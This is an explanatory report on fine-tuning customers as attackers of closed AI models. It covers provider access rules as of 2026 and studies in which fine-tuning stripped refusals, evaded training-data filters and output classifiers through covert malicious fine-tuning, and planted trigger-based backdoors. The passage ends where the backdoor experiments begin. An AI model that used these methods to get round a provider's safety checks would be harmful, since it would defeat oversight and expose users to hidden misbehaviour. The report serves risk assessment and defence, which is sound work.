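# Fine-tuning customers as attackers: what they can do to closed AI models, and what stops them

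## What a fine-tuning customer controls and what the provider keeps

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Some AI companies sell this as a service. A customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private copy of one of its models on them. The company keeps the copy, and the customer uses it over the internet. Most customers want something ordinary, such as answers in a fixed format. But a customer with bad intentions can use the same access to alter a model that its developer has trained to be safe. How much harm that customer can do depends partly on what the access includes.

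### Models, weights and refusals

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one. The computation uses a list of numbers called weights, and large models have billions of them. To set these numbers, the developer starts with random values, runs the model over a very large body of text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

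The result can continue any text but makes a poor assistant. So the developer trains it further, on conversations and on ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with building a weapon. Refusals come from the same weights as every other answer, not from a separate list of forbidden subjects, so training for a different purpose can disturb them. (A provider may also run filters around the model as separate programs, which fine-tuning does not alter.) OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* warns customers about a harmless version of this effect. If 60% of the answers in the training data are refusals, and only 5% should be, the tuned model will probably refuse too often. Fine-tuning could also make a model refuse too rarely, through the same mechanism.

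Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and retrain it. A closed model's weights stay on the provider's computers, and other people can only send the model text and get text back. A fine-tuning API (an API is an interface through which one program uses another) gives customers an intermediate level of access, since they can change the weights without holding them. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) called this "gray-box" access in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*. They argued that security research had mostly assumed an attacker who either has the full weights or can only send text.

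A customer can also steer a model without training it, by writing instructions into each request. This is called prompting, and it doesn't change the weights. OpenAI's customer guide, *Model optimization*, lists the commercial advantages of fine-tuning over prompting: it can use more examples than fit into one request, it makes requests shorter and cheaper, and it can enable a small model to do the job of a larger one. Fine-tuning is also useful to an attacker because behaviour trained into the weights persists from one request to the next, and nobody can find it by reading the instructions.

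### Examples, preferences and scores

OpenAI has offered three kinds of tuning, which differ in what the customer supplies. A 2025 talk, as summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer, described them as imitation, "more like this, less like that", and learning to figure it out.

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts together with the answers it wants, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Training raises their probability, token by token. This is the default method, and it also works with images as input.

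In direct preference optimization, the customer supplies two answers to each prompt and marks the better one. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. A setting called beta, between 0 and 2, controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour. Lower values favour the new preferences more often, according to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*. OpenAI suggests running supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, then starting the preference job from the resulting model.

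In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores answers, and doesn't need to supply example answers. The model generates several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and the system adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a text comparison, a short program, another language model with written marking instructions, or a weighted mixture of these. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the method is available only for o4-mini, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), and cannot teach a model a task it never succeeds at, because there is no success to reinforce.

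In supervised tuning, the answers spell out the behaviour the customer wants, so a reviewer can look for it there. With a grader, the scoring rule defines some of that behaviour, so a reviewer who reads only the prompts sees only part of the job.

### An ordinary job from upload to use

OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, but its documentation still describes each step. Suppose an insurer wants an assistant that answers policyholders in the house style. Its staff write sample conversations, each with a question and the answer they want. In *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI sets a minimum of 10 examples, recommends starting with 50 good ones, and reports improvements with 50 to 100, so one person can write a useful dataset in an afternoon. OpenAI also advises customers to include the assistant's standing instructions in every example, because without them a model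 with few examples has to learn the task from those examples alone.

The insurer uploads the file and starts a job, specifying the file, the kind of tuning and the base model, which is the model to be tuned. The base can be one of OpenAI's own models or one that the insurer tuned earlier, so a customer can tune the same model repeatedly.

The provider also screens the customer's examples before training. For reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI runs an automated check when the job starts rather than when the customer uploads the file, and customers can reuse a file that has passed in later jobs without another wait. Pelrine and colleagues encountered a similar filter on supervised fine-tuning jobs for GPT-4 in 2023.

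Most training jobs make several complete passes, called epochs, through the examples. The batch size is the number of examples the system processes before each adjustment of the weights, and the learning rate determines how large the adjustment is. A customer can leave all three settings at OpenAI's defaults. The sample job in OpenAI's guide made ten passes over its data and finished about fifteen minutes after it was created; big jobs take hours. After each epoch the system saves a checkpoint, a complete and usable copy of the model, and the customer can choose among the last three. An earlier checkpoint may be better because a model that trains for too long starts to memorise its examples.

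Before the insurer can deploy the tuned model, OpenAI tests it for 13 categories of harmful output and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. OpenAI tells the customer which categories the model failed so that the customer can revise the data and train again, but a dishonest customer gets this information too.

If the model passes, OpenAI gives the insurer the model's name but not the model file. When a policyholder types a question into the insurer's website, the insurer's software adds its instructions and sends both to OpenAI, along with the name of the tuned model. OpenAI's computers run the model and return an answer, which the software shows to the policyholder. The policyholder deals only with the insurer and may not know that OpenAI or a tuned model is involved.

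### Who controls what

The table shows what an attacker in the insurer's place would control and what the provider would keep, along with the ranges that customers can choose from in OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*.

| Part of the system | What the customer can do | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Write every prompt and answer, and exclude chosen answers from training | The right to screen the file and reject it |
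| Training settings | Choose 1 to 50 epochs, a batch size of 1 to 256, a multiplier on the learning rate and, for preferences, beta | The defaults and the training procedure itself |
| Grader | Write it, for reinforcement jobs | The choice of permitted grader types |
| Weights | Pick the base model and use the tuned one by name | Every copy of both |
| Application | Write the instructions, choose the users, edit answers before showing them | The power to stop serving the model |
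| Other customers' models | Nothing | Full control |

The most important thing the attacker lacks is the model's weights. Someone who has the weights can inspect the model's internal calculations, run it unmonitored, and keep it indefinitely. A fine-tuning customer can do none of this, and when OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the models tuned from it.

The attacker also does not control the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. In supervised tuning this is ordinarily the probability of the example answers, and the customer cannot add anything to it. An attacker with the weights could, for instance, write an objective that rewards harmful answers to some questions and penalises any visible change on others. A fine-tuning customer has to get this effect indirectly, by choosing examples. Reinforcement tuning gives the customer more control, because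 the customer writes the grader, which determines much of the objective, but OpenAI still supplies the procedure that turns the grader's scores into new weights.

OpenAI promises to reserve each custom model for the customer who made it. A post on its developer forum, *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?*, quotes a company FAQ saying that OpenAI does not use custom models to train other models. OpenAI's *Your data* says that the company does not train its general models on uploaded data either, unless the customer opts in to sharing it. Outsiders largely have to take these promises on trust. If OpenAI keeps them, a malicious fine-tuning job does not change the model that everyone else uses, and any harm has to come from what the attacker does with the tuned copy.

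The provider has the training file, the settings, the grader, the base model and the tuned model, so it can compare the two models in ways that no customer can. It also handles the traffic. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. It keeps training files and job records until the customer deletes them.

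This view has gaps. Customers whom OpenAI has approved for stricter privacy terms can have the content of their requests left out of the abuse logs, and they then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI may still store their training files and job records, and it reserves the right to withdraw the exemption for particular models and customers when it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. The provider also doesn't see what happens beyond its own servers, so it cannot tell from a request whether the customer's software will alter the answer before it reaches the user, or what anyone will do with the answer afterwards.

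### Terms for what an attacker might plant

A backdoor is a trained behaviour that occurs only in response to a particular input or condition. Otherwise the model answers normally, so a tester who never triggers the backdoor will not find it.

The trigger is the input or condition that switches the backdoor on. It might be a word, a subject, a date or a type of user. Whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger, but the provider has to search for it among everything people might type.

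Data poisoning means slipping harmful examples into training data that someone else will use. In this case the customer is a victim. Pelrine and colleagues point to applications that collect training data from their users, where an outsider could plant harmful examples and the developer would unknowingly train a harmful model. Researchers often also use the term for customers who put harmful examples into their own files, but for an assessor these are two different attackers, and only the customer has an account with the provider.

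Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples. A model trained on bad answers in one field might then give malicious advice in fields the data didn't cover. The behaviour needs no trigger and can appear even if the customer didn't intend it.

### Helping the attacker and harming someone else

A malicious customer may want a tuned model to help with something the base model refuses to help with, or to harm other people who use it. Pelrine and colleagues divided their experiments along this line. When they removed refusals or got the model to disclose private information, the developer who tuned the model also typed the requests. The end user was the target in the experiments that trained the model to spread misinformation or put malicious links into code.

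An attacker who wants help with harmful tasks can be the fine-tuned model's only user, so nothing has to be hidden from the user. The model has to pass the provider's checks, answer requests the untuned model would have refused, and answer them competently. A model that agrees to everything but lost its competence in training is of little use. Even a competent one is useful only to the extent that it improves on the alternatives, which include open-weight models and attempts to persuade the untuned model to comply. The attacker also remains exposed because every harmful request passes through the provider's computers.

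An attacker who wants to harm other people needs them to use the application and keep trusting it. The tuned model should therefore behave well nearly all the time, and its traffic may look innocent for weeks. A customer who runs the whole application has simpler tools than fine-tuning, since they already write the model's instructions and can change any answer before a user sees it. Fine-tuning adds more when someone other than the attacker inspects the application, such as an employer whose engineer did the tuning or a client who bought the finished product. The employer or client can read the instructions and the software, but neither they nor the attacker can interpret the weights, and only the attacker knows what the model was trained on.

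Asking the tuned model openly harmful questions gives the provider a fair chance of catching a customer who only wanted to remove its refusals. But a model with a backdoor can pass the same test if none of the questions contains the trigger.

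## Which companies still let customers fine-tune closed models

Fine-tuning access to closed models became much harder for new customers to get during 2026. By November, OpenAI accepted new fine-tuning jobs only from customers who already used its fine-tuning service, and Amazon's cloud no longer offered fine-tuning for any Claude model. Microsoft had scheduled a similar restriction for most of the OpenAI models it resells. Google and Amazon still accepted new customers, but only for some of their own models.

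### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in three steps. OpenAI says that on May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

A tuned model keeps running until OpenAI retires its base model, which has already happened for many customers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the last day for tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, so customers can no longer use that method. They also can't repeat the experiments Pelrine and colleagues ran in 2023, which tuned GPT-4. According to OpenAI, supervised tuning was available for three GPT-4.1 models in June, of which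 GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini remain.

In October OpenAI announced that it would shut down those two models on January 14, 2027, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will be able to use it for about a week. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance concerns require less. It gave no reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI sells some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but it doesn't say whether this includes fine-tuned models.

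OpenAI gave developers a commercial reason for ending fine-tuning. In an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company wrote that models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting had become cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages don't mention safety. In the forum threads *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* and *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, developers guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money or was short of computing power. The closure keeps some attackers out, but it is not evidence that OpenAI found the risk unacceptable.

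### Microsoft's longer timetable

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Microsoft Foundry, and sets its own terms for fine-tuning them. As of May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed the closed models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5. Customers can also fine-tune several open-weight models on Foundry.

In June, Microsoft published a schedule for retiring all of these closed models except GPT-5 between October 1 and October 16, 2026. New customers cannot tune a base model after it retires. Existing customers can keep training until at least April 2027, and their tuned models will run until October 2027.

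Microsoft had already changed these dates once, and may have done so again since June. In February, davevoutila, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a post on Microsoft's official blog, promised existing customers GPT-4o training until at least the end of September 2026. The June schedule added about six months. The post also advertised Foundry as the only place to tune GPT-4o from April onwards, and invited customers to bring their training data and reuse their OpenAI code, provided they signed up by March 31. When one company restricts tuning, customers, including attackers, may be able to move to another company that sells the same model. If both companies keep to their schedules, tuned copies of GPT-4.1 will run at Microsoft for nine months after OpenAI shuts down its own.

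For deprecated models in general, Microsoft counts an Azure subscription (a billing account on Microsoft's cloud) as an existing customer only if it has previously deployed that version of the model. A new subscription in the same organisation does not inherit that status. Microsoft has a separate retirement schedule for fine-tuned models and does not say whether the same test decides who may fine-tune. If it does, a subscription that used GPT-4.1 once and then sat idle would still qualify, whereas OpenAI's 60-day rule would have excluded it.

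GPT-5 is the strongest OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune in Microsoft's Foundry, and they can do so only through reinforcement learning. At the end of May, Microsoft moved GPT-5 tuning from a private preview to "gated" general availability, meaning it is a finished product with restricted access. The base model retires on February 6, 2027, and the June schedule has no separate date for its tuned versions.

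### Google's partly gated list

Google offers tuning only through Google Cloud, its service for businesses. Its simpler Gemini API has had no tunable model since Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*.

The list of Gemini models that customers can tune is harder to establish. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* used Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) gives the fullest list: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the 2.5 Pro and Flash series. It is a weak source, though, because it is a short news item based on Google's documentation.

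Customers have described narrower access. In spring 2026, one customer could not tune any Gemini 3.x model (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). Later, Dev_Team1 found only the 2.5 models on the tuning menu and asked Google to approve the team's project for 3.1 Flash-Lite (*Allowlist request*). The reply referred the team to a sales representative. Google's documentation can therefore list a model that most customers still need permission to tune, and this may also be true of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

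The 2.5 models have been easier to get. According to documentation from December 2025, Google Cloud let every project run at least one tuning job at a time by default, with up to 10 million text examples per dataset. Google also offers preference tuning, which it describes in *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. The announcement *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* limits it to 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite.

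Google may have already shut down Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a customer asked Google whether their tuned copies of the model would stop working when the base model shut down on October 17, 2026. The customer in the spring thread gave the shutdown date as June 17, so Google seems to have postponed it at least once.

### Amazon Bedrock after Claude

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. In November 2024 it began letting customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model at the time. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service where customers could fine-tune a Claude model.

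Customers can no longer fine-tune Claude on Amazon Bedrock. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model they could tune, in just one American region. But AWS had classed the model as "legacy" in that region on March 10, and it accepts no new tuning jobs on legacy models, according to its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. In May, Sawers still named Claude on Bedrock as an alternative for OpenAI's customers. AWS withdrew the model from the region on September 10. Some tuned copies could still be running, because AWS lets customers make private arrangements with a model's developer after withdrawal.

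Customers can still fine-tune four of Amazon's own text models: Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite. They can use supervised tuning, reinforcement tuning or distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's answers. *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) gives a range of 1 to 5 passes through the data, far fewer than OpenAI allows. None of the four had legacy status in November 2026. Amazon is cutting back development of several other Nova models, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*.

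New customers face few formal obstacles on Bedrock. Since October 2025, AWS has given accounts with the right permissions access to all its models by default, according to its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*.

The table gives the position in November 2026, with Microsoft's dates taken from its June schedule and Google's models from mid-2026 sources.

| Provider | Tunable closed models | Kind of tuning | Who can start a job | End date |
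|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised, preference | Existing active customers | New jobs: January 6, 2027. Tuned models: January 14, 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 (three sizes), o4-mini | Supervised for all but o4-mini; preference for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1; reinforcement for o4-mini | Existing customers | New jobs: April 2027 at the earliest. Tuned models: October 2027 |
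| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Customers with restricted access | Base model: February 6, 2027 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 3.5 Flash (approval unclear); Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (approval needed); Gemini 2.5 Pro (possibly retired) | Supervised; preference for 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Google Cloud customers, with approval for some models | 2.5 Pro: reportedly October 17, 2026. Others: not established |
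| Amazon Bedrock | Nova Micro, Lite, Pro and 2 Lite | Supervised, reinforcement, distillation | AWS customers with the right permissions | None announced |
| Amazon Bedrock | No Claude model | None | Nobody | Ended September 10, 2026 |

### How far the tunable models lag behind

*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced fine-tuning for OpenAI's flagship model at the time, three months after its release. In autumn 2026 the flagship is GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but the newest model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI dates from April 2025. Microsoft customers with access to GPT-5 can fine-tune that model, which dates from August 2025.

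OpenAI's advice to customers suggests that the models they can still fine-tune are well behind the best. OpenAI recommends that users of GPT-4.1 move to GPT-6 Luna, the same replacement it recommends for GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. Over the summer it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, and it describes Astra as generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying coherent during long tasks. None of this measures how useful the models would be to an attacker.

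Amazon Bedrock serves both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, according to Sim's *AWS Bedrock models*, but the July list of models that customers could fine-tune had nothing from OpenAI and no Claude model newer than Claude 3 Haiku.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is the most likely exception, if ordinary customers can tune it. Even then, they may not use all of its ability. In its 2025 documentation, Google Cloud advised customers to turn a tuned model's thinking off or down to its lowest setting, because supervised tuning trains the model only on answers, not on the reasoning before them. Customers can ignore that advice, but the tuned model may then perform less well.

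The lag matters most to an attacker who wants help with something difficult, since removing refusals from an older model doesn't make it more capable. It matters less to an attacker who wants to harm an application's users, because a model from 2025 can still answer an insurer's customers, for example, convincingly enough to keep their trust.

### Who is left as a possible attacker

New customers of OpenAI or Microsoft can no longer fine-tune most of the models those companies sell. They can still try Google or Amazon, or fine-tune an open-weight model without anyone's permission. The restrictions therefore leave fewer anonymous newcomers able to fine-tune closed models, and they make existing access more valuable. The points below are inferred from the sign-up rules, not from known incidents.

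An attacker who wants to fine-tune an OpenAI model now needs an account that already has access. Some attackers may already have one, and others could buy or steal one. A stolen account would come with a record of harmless jobs, which might make a new job look less suspicious. But OpenAI's 60-day rule left access mainly to accounts in regular use, whose owners might notice a job they didn't start. Customers' account security therefore matters more than it did when anyone could open a new account and start fine-tuning. At Microsoft, customers can copy a tuned model from one subscription to another, so anyone investigating a suspicious job has to check other subscriptions as well as the one that trained the model.

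Approval applies to a company, but the attacker may be one of its employees. Microsoft's permissions offer some protection against this. According to its guide, a person with the ordinary user role can train a model, but only someone with the owner role can deploy it, so an engineer without the owner role would need a colleague to put the model into use.

The restrictions also affect people who test these services for weaknesses. A research group that had not fine-tuned an OpenAI model before May 2026 cannot run its own experiments on OpenAI's checks, while an attacker with an older account can keep fine-tuning until January.

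Finally, an attacker who finished training before the closures doesn't need a new fine-tuning job. Under Microsoft's June schedule, a GPT-4.1 model backdoored in early 2026 could stay in use until October 2027.

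## Experiments in which fine-tuning removed a model's refusals

In 2023, researchers began testing whether a customer could use OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's refusals. They succeeded with GPT-3.5 Turbo and then with GPT-4, at costs ranging from under 20 cents to about $245. OpenAI has since retired both models, so the percentages below are historical, but how the refusals failed and how OpenAI's checks responded are still relevant to the models that customers can fine-tune today.

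### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and, on their own computers, Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

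The experiments used three kinds of training data. The first paired openly harmful requests with answers that complied. The second contained nothing openly harmful but trained the model to put obedience first. The third was ordinary data from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
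|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the model different standing instructions with each dataset.)

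Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates for Llama. By comparison, developers use thousands or millions of examples to make a model safe. As far as the researchers could tell, none of their attacks triggered OpenAI's check on training data.

The harmful training examples did not overlap with the 330 test requests, so the model can't have learned its answers from them. The same researchers concluded in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), that the training had added no new harmful behaviour and had only removed what kept the model from behaving harmfully. If so, the attacker gets only what the base model already knew, which for GPT-3.5 Turbo was not much.

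### GPT-4 and a stricter filter

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4, the strongest model available that year, on 340 harmful examples. Before tuning, GPT-4 complied with 4 of their 59 test requests, all four mild (one was for an article promoting gambling). Afterwards it complied with 56. They estimated that the whole attack cost under $245, most of it for writing the initial requests.

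The tuned model also remained nearly as capable as untuned GPT-4. It scored 81.3% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects, compared with 82.0% for untuned GPT-4 and 69.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It lost about three points on a test of common-sense reasoning.

Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 harder requests, on subjects such as theft and malware. The tuned model answered ten of them straight away. It refused the other six until the researchers persuaded it over several turns of conversation, which did not work on the original GPT-4. One of the researchers read and rated the answers to the 59 test requests, so the success rate measures how many answers looked useful to a reader, not whether anyone could have carried out the instructions.

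OpenAI cooperated with this study and added filtering after seeing the results. The 340 examples still got through when Zhan and colleagues published in November 2023. By December they no longer did, according to Pelrine and colleagues, who ran their own experiments with the new filter in place.

The filter rejected openly harmful data from Pelrine and colleagues, whether they submitted 10 examples or 100. It accepted all their harmless datasets, but fine-tuning on some of these made GPT-4 much more likely to give harmful answers. Untuned GPT-4 gave the most harmful kind of answer to 0.8% of 520 harmful requests. After four different fine-tuning jobs on harmless data, the rate ranged from 1.3% to 80.8%.

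The higher figures depend on the researchers' having worded their requests to encourage an answer, though untuned GPT-4 refused even then. When they put the same requests plainly to the worst of the tuned models, its rate of harmful answers fell from 80.8% to 3.5%. A provider that tested this model with plain requests would have found it nearly as safe as the original.

Phrasing probably also explains why Pelrine and colleagues measured a rate of 63.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo before any tuning, while Qi and colleagues never got above 5.5%. Percentages from different papers on this subject aren't directly comparable.

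Pelrine and colleagues also trained GPT-4 to disclose private email addresses. The filter blocked two datasets that another group had used for this purpose on weaker models, but it let theirs through. They asked the tuned model for the addresses of 20 AI researchers who did not appear in the training data, and it got 10 right. Eight of those followed a pattern simple enough to guess, so only the other two are real evidence of a leak. Pelrine and colleagues' other fine-tuning experiments targeted the model's users. They reported that the filter failed to stop most of their attempts across all these experiments.

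### When harmless data does the damage

An honest customer can weaken a model's refusals without knowing it. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass through Alpaca, a harmless dataset, raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. For both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama, and with every harmless dataset tested, the rate rose most on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Training Llama more aggressively than Meta recommends generally increased the rate further.

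Later studies found the same effect in other models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned two small open-weight models on Alpaca and on Dolly, five times for each combination. In every case, the models complied with substantially more of 440 unsafe requests after tuning. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that one pass through Dolly also substantially raised compliance in a Llama 3.1 model and two Qwen 2.5 models, the largest with 32 billion weights.

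Training on recipes and trivia can make a model more willing to help a fraudster, mainly because of what is new to the model in the data, whether in content or style. Fraser and colleagues tested whether any further training would disturb the weights that produce refusals. They used the same procedure but trained a model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, so the content was no longer new to it. Compliance with unsafe requests rose only slightly.

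A second possibility is that the model forgets which requests are harmful. *DataShield* (2026) reports evidence against this from measurements of models' internal calculations. After tuning on harmless data, the models still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but their tendency to comply had grown. This fits the earlier suggestion by Qi and colleagues that training a model to be more helpful works against its training to be harmless.

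The size of the effect is hard to predict. In the experiments on GPT-4, 1,000 examples from Alpaca barely changed the rate, while 100 harmless examples from another source raised it to 71.2%. Results can also vary when the data and settings stay the same. Fraser and colleagues trained one model repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training, and at one point found compliance rates ranging from 73% to 82%.

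All this makes it hard to tell an attacker from an ordinary customer. Suppose an insurer trains a model on thousands of real conversations with policyholders, and the result complies with a quarter of harmful requests. The provider sees clean data and a weakened model, as it would if the customer had picked clean data in order to weaken the model. Qi and colleagues predicted in October 2023 that attackers would try this, and Pelrine and colleagues showed two months later that it could work on GPT-4. The provider can refuse to deploy the model either way, but it can't infer intent from the data or the test result. If it bans every customer whose model fails a safety test, it will mostly ban people who did nothing wrong, including some whose data an outsider has poisoned. An attacker whose model fails can claim to be surprised by the result and try again.

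Some distinction remains between malicious and ordinary fine-tuning. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, openly harmful data weakened refusals far more than the benign datasets Alpaca and Dolly did, and an attacker who takes this quick route leaves evidence of intent in the training file.

Stanford HAI's brief concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than regulators had assumed, so policymakers should worry less about the distinction and more about how people use the models. This seems right about the effort needed to remove refusals in 2023. It is less convincing about what happens once the refusals are gone, because the customer of a closed model still has to send every harmful request through the provider's computers.

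### Covert malicious fine-tuning

Halawi and colleagues targeted that remaining advantage in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024). They tuned GPT-4 on a dataset in which each example looked innocent, and the tuned model acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time.

This dataset was malicious as a whole, unlike the harmless data that damages models by accident, and its makers designed it so that nobody would notice by reading the examples. The tuned model also got past safety evaluations and past classifiers that read incoming requests and outgoing answers. These defences cover all three points at which a provider normally checks: before training, after training and during use. An attacker who gets past all of them faces little risk from having to use the provider's computers.

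The result covers only one model, since retired, and the defences that the researchers tested. The 99% measures how often the model acted on harmful instructions, but not how well it did so. Still, Halawi and colleagues had reason to question whether a provider can secure this kind of access against a sophisticated attacker at all. Researchers have since tried to catch malicious fine-tuning jobs with auditing agents, AI systems that investigate the whole job.

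### What later models and filters changed

Much less public evidence exists about the closed models that customers could tune after GPT-4. Fraser and colleagues ran a small set of experiments on GPT-4o mini but couldn't compare it properly with their open-weight models, because OpenAI discloses little about the training and gives customers little control over it. *Jailbreak-Tuning*, a 2025 conference paper, says that earlier attacks were blocked by modern filters, succeeded only partly or made answers worse. But it reports that fine-tuning could still make tunable models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply fully with seriously harmful requests.

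Experiments in which researchers control the training help to explain this. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that ordinary supervised tuning on 300 harmful examples raised five instruction-following models' compliance with harmful requests from near zero to over 96%. There was no filter, so the experiment tested only the models' own safety training, which did very little to prevent the change. Refusals seem to be about as easy to train away as they were in 2023. If tuned closed models have become safer since then, the reason is probably the checks that providers put around the training, or changes in the training procedure itself.

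### Why these results say little about backdoors

In the experiments that removed a model's refusals, the person who fine-tuned the model also typed the harmful requests. The victims would be people who never use the model, such as the target of a fraud or the owner of a hacked computer. The researchers therefore measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, because that is what such an attacker cares about.

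An attacker who wants to harm the model's own users needs the harmful behaviour to appear only when the trigger does, even if the user rewords a question or the conversation runs long. A 95% compliance rate on openly harmful requests doesn't measure whether fine-tuning can achieve this. An insurer's policyholders, for example, don't ask for malware, and a model that had only lost its refusals would answer their questions about claims as before.

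Covert malicious fine-tuning comes closest to a backdoor, because the tuned model looks safe to a tester but isn't. But the attacker personally brings out the harmful behaviour every time. A backdoor aimed at other people has to activate on something they type, or on a condition that arises without their help.

Installing a backdoor is also a different training task from removing refusals. Ten examples were enough to remove refusals, which releases abilities the base model already has. For a backdoor, the model has to learn something new, which is when to behave badly and when not to. Separate experiments are needed to measure how many examples that takes.

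## Experiments in which fine-tuning planted hidden or broadly harmful behaviour

Researchers have also used fine-tuning to make closed models behave badly towards people who asked for nothing harmful. In some experiments the bad behaviour spread to subjects the training data didn't cover, while in others it stayed hidden until a particular condition was met. Hidden behaviour gives an attacker more control, but it has to get through the provider's tests undetected.

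### How training ties a behaviour to a condition

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each example answer given its prompt. If the answers vary with some feature of the prompts, the model fits the examples better by responding to that feature than by changing all its answers in the same way. Over many weight updates, it learns to make its answers depend on that feature.

Honest customers routinely use fine-tuning to make a model's behaviour depend on the input. An insurer may want long answers to questions about claims and short ones to questions about opening hours, and the model learns this rule from the examples without being told it. It learns a backdoor in the same way, and the training procedure does not distinguish useful conditions from malicious ones.

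A fine-tuned model can still perform normally on ordinary requests because they don't contain the trigger. Its existing answers to those requests already fit the training examples fairly well, so training changes them little. But the model may learn the trigger too loosely and misbehave on inputs that only resemble it.

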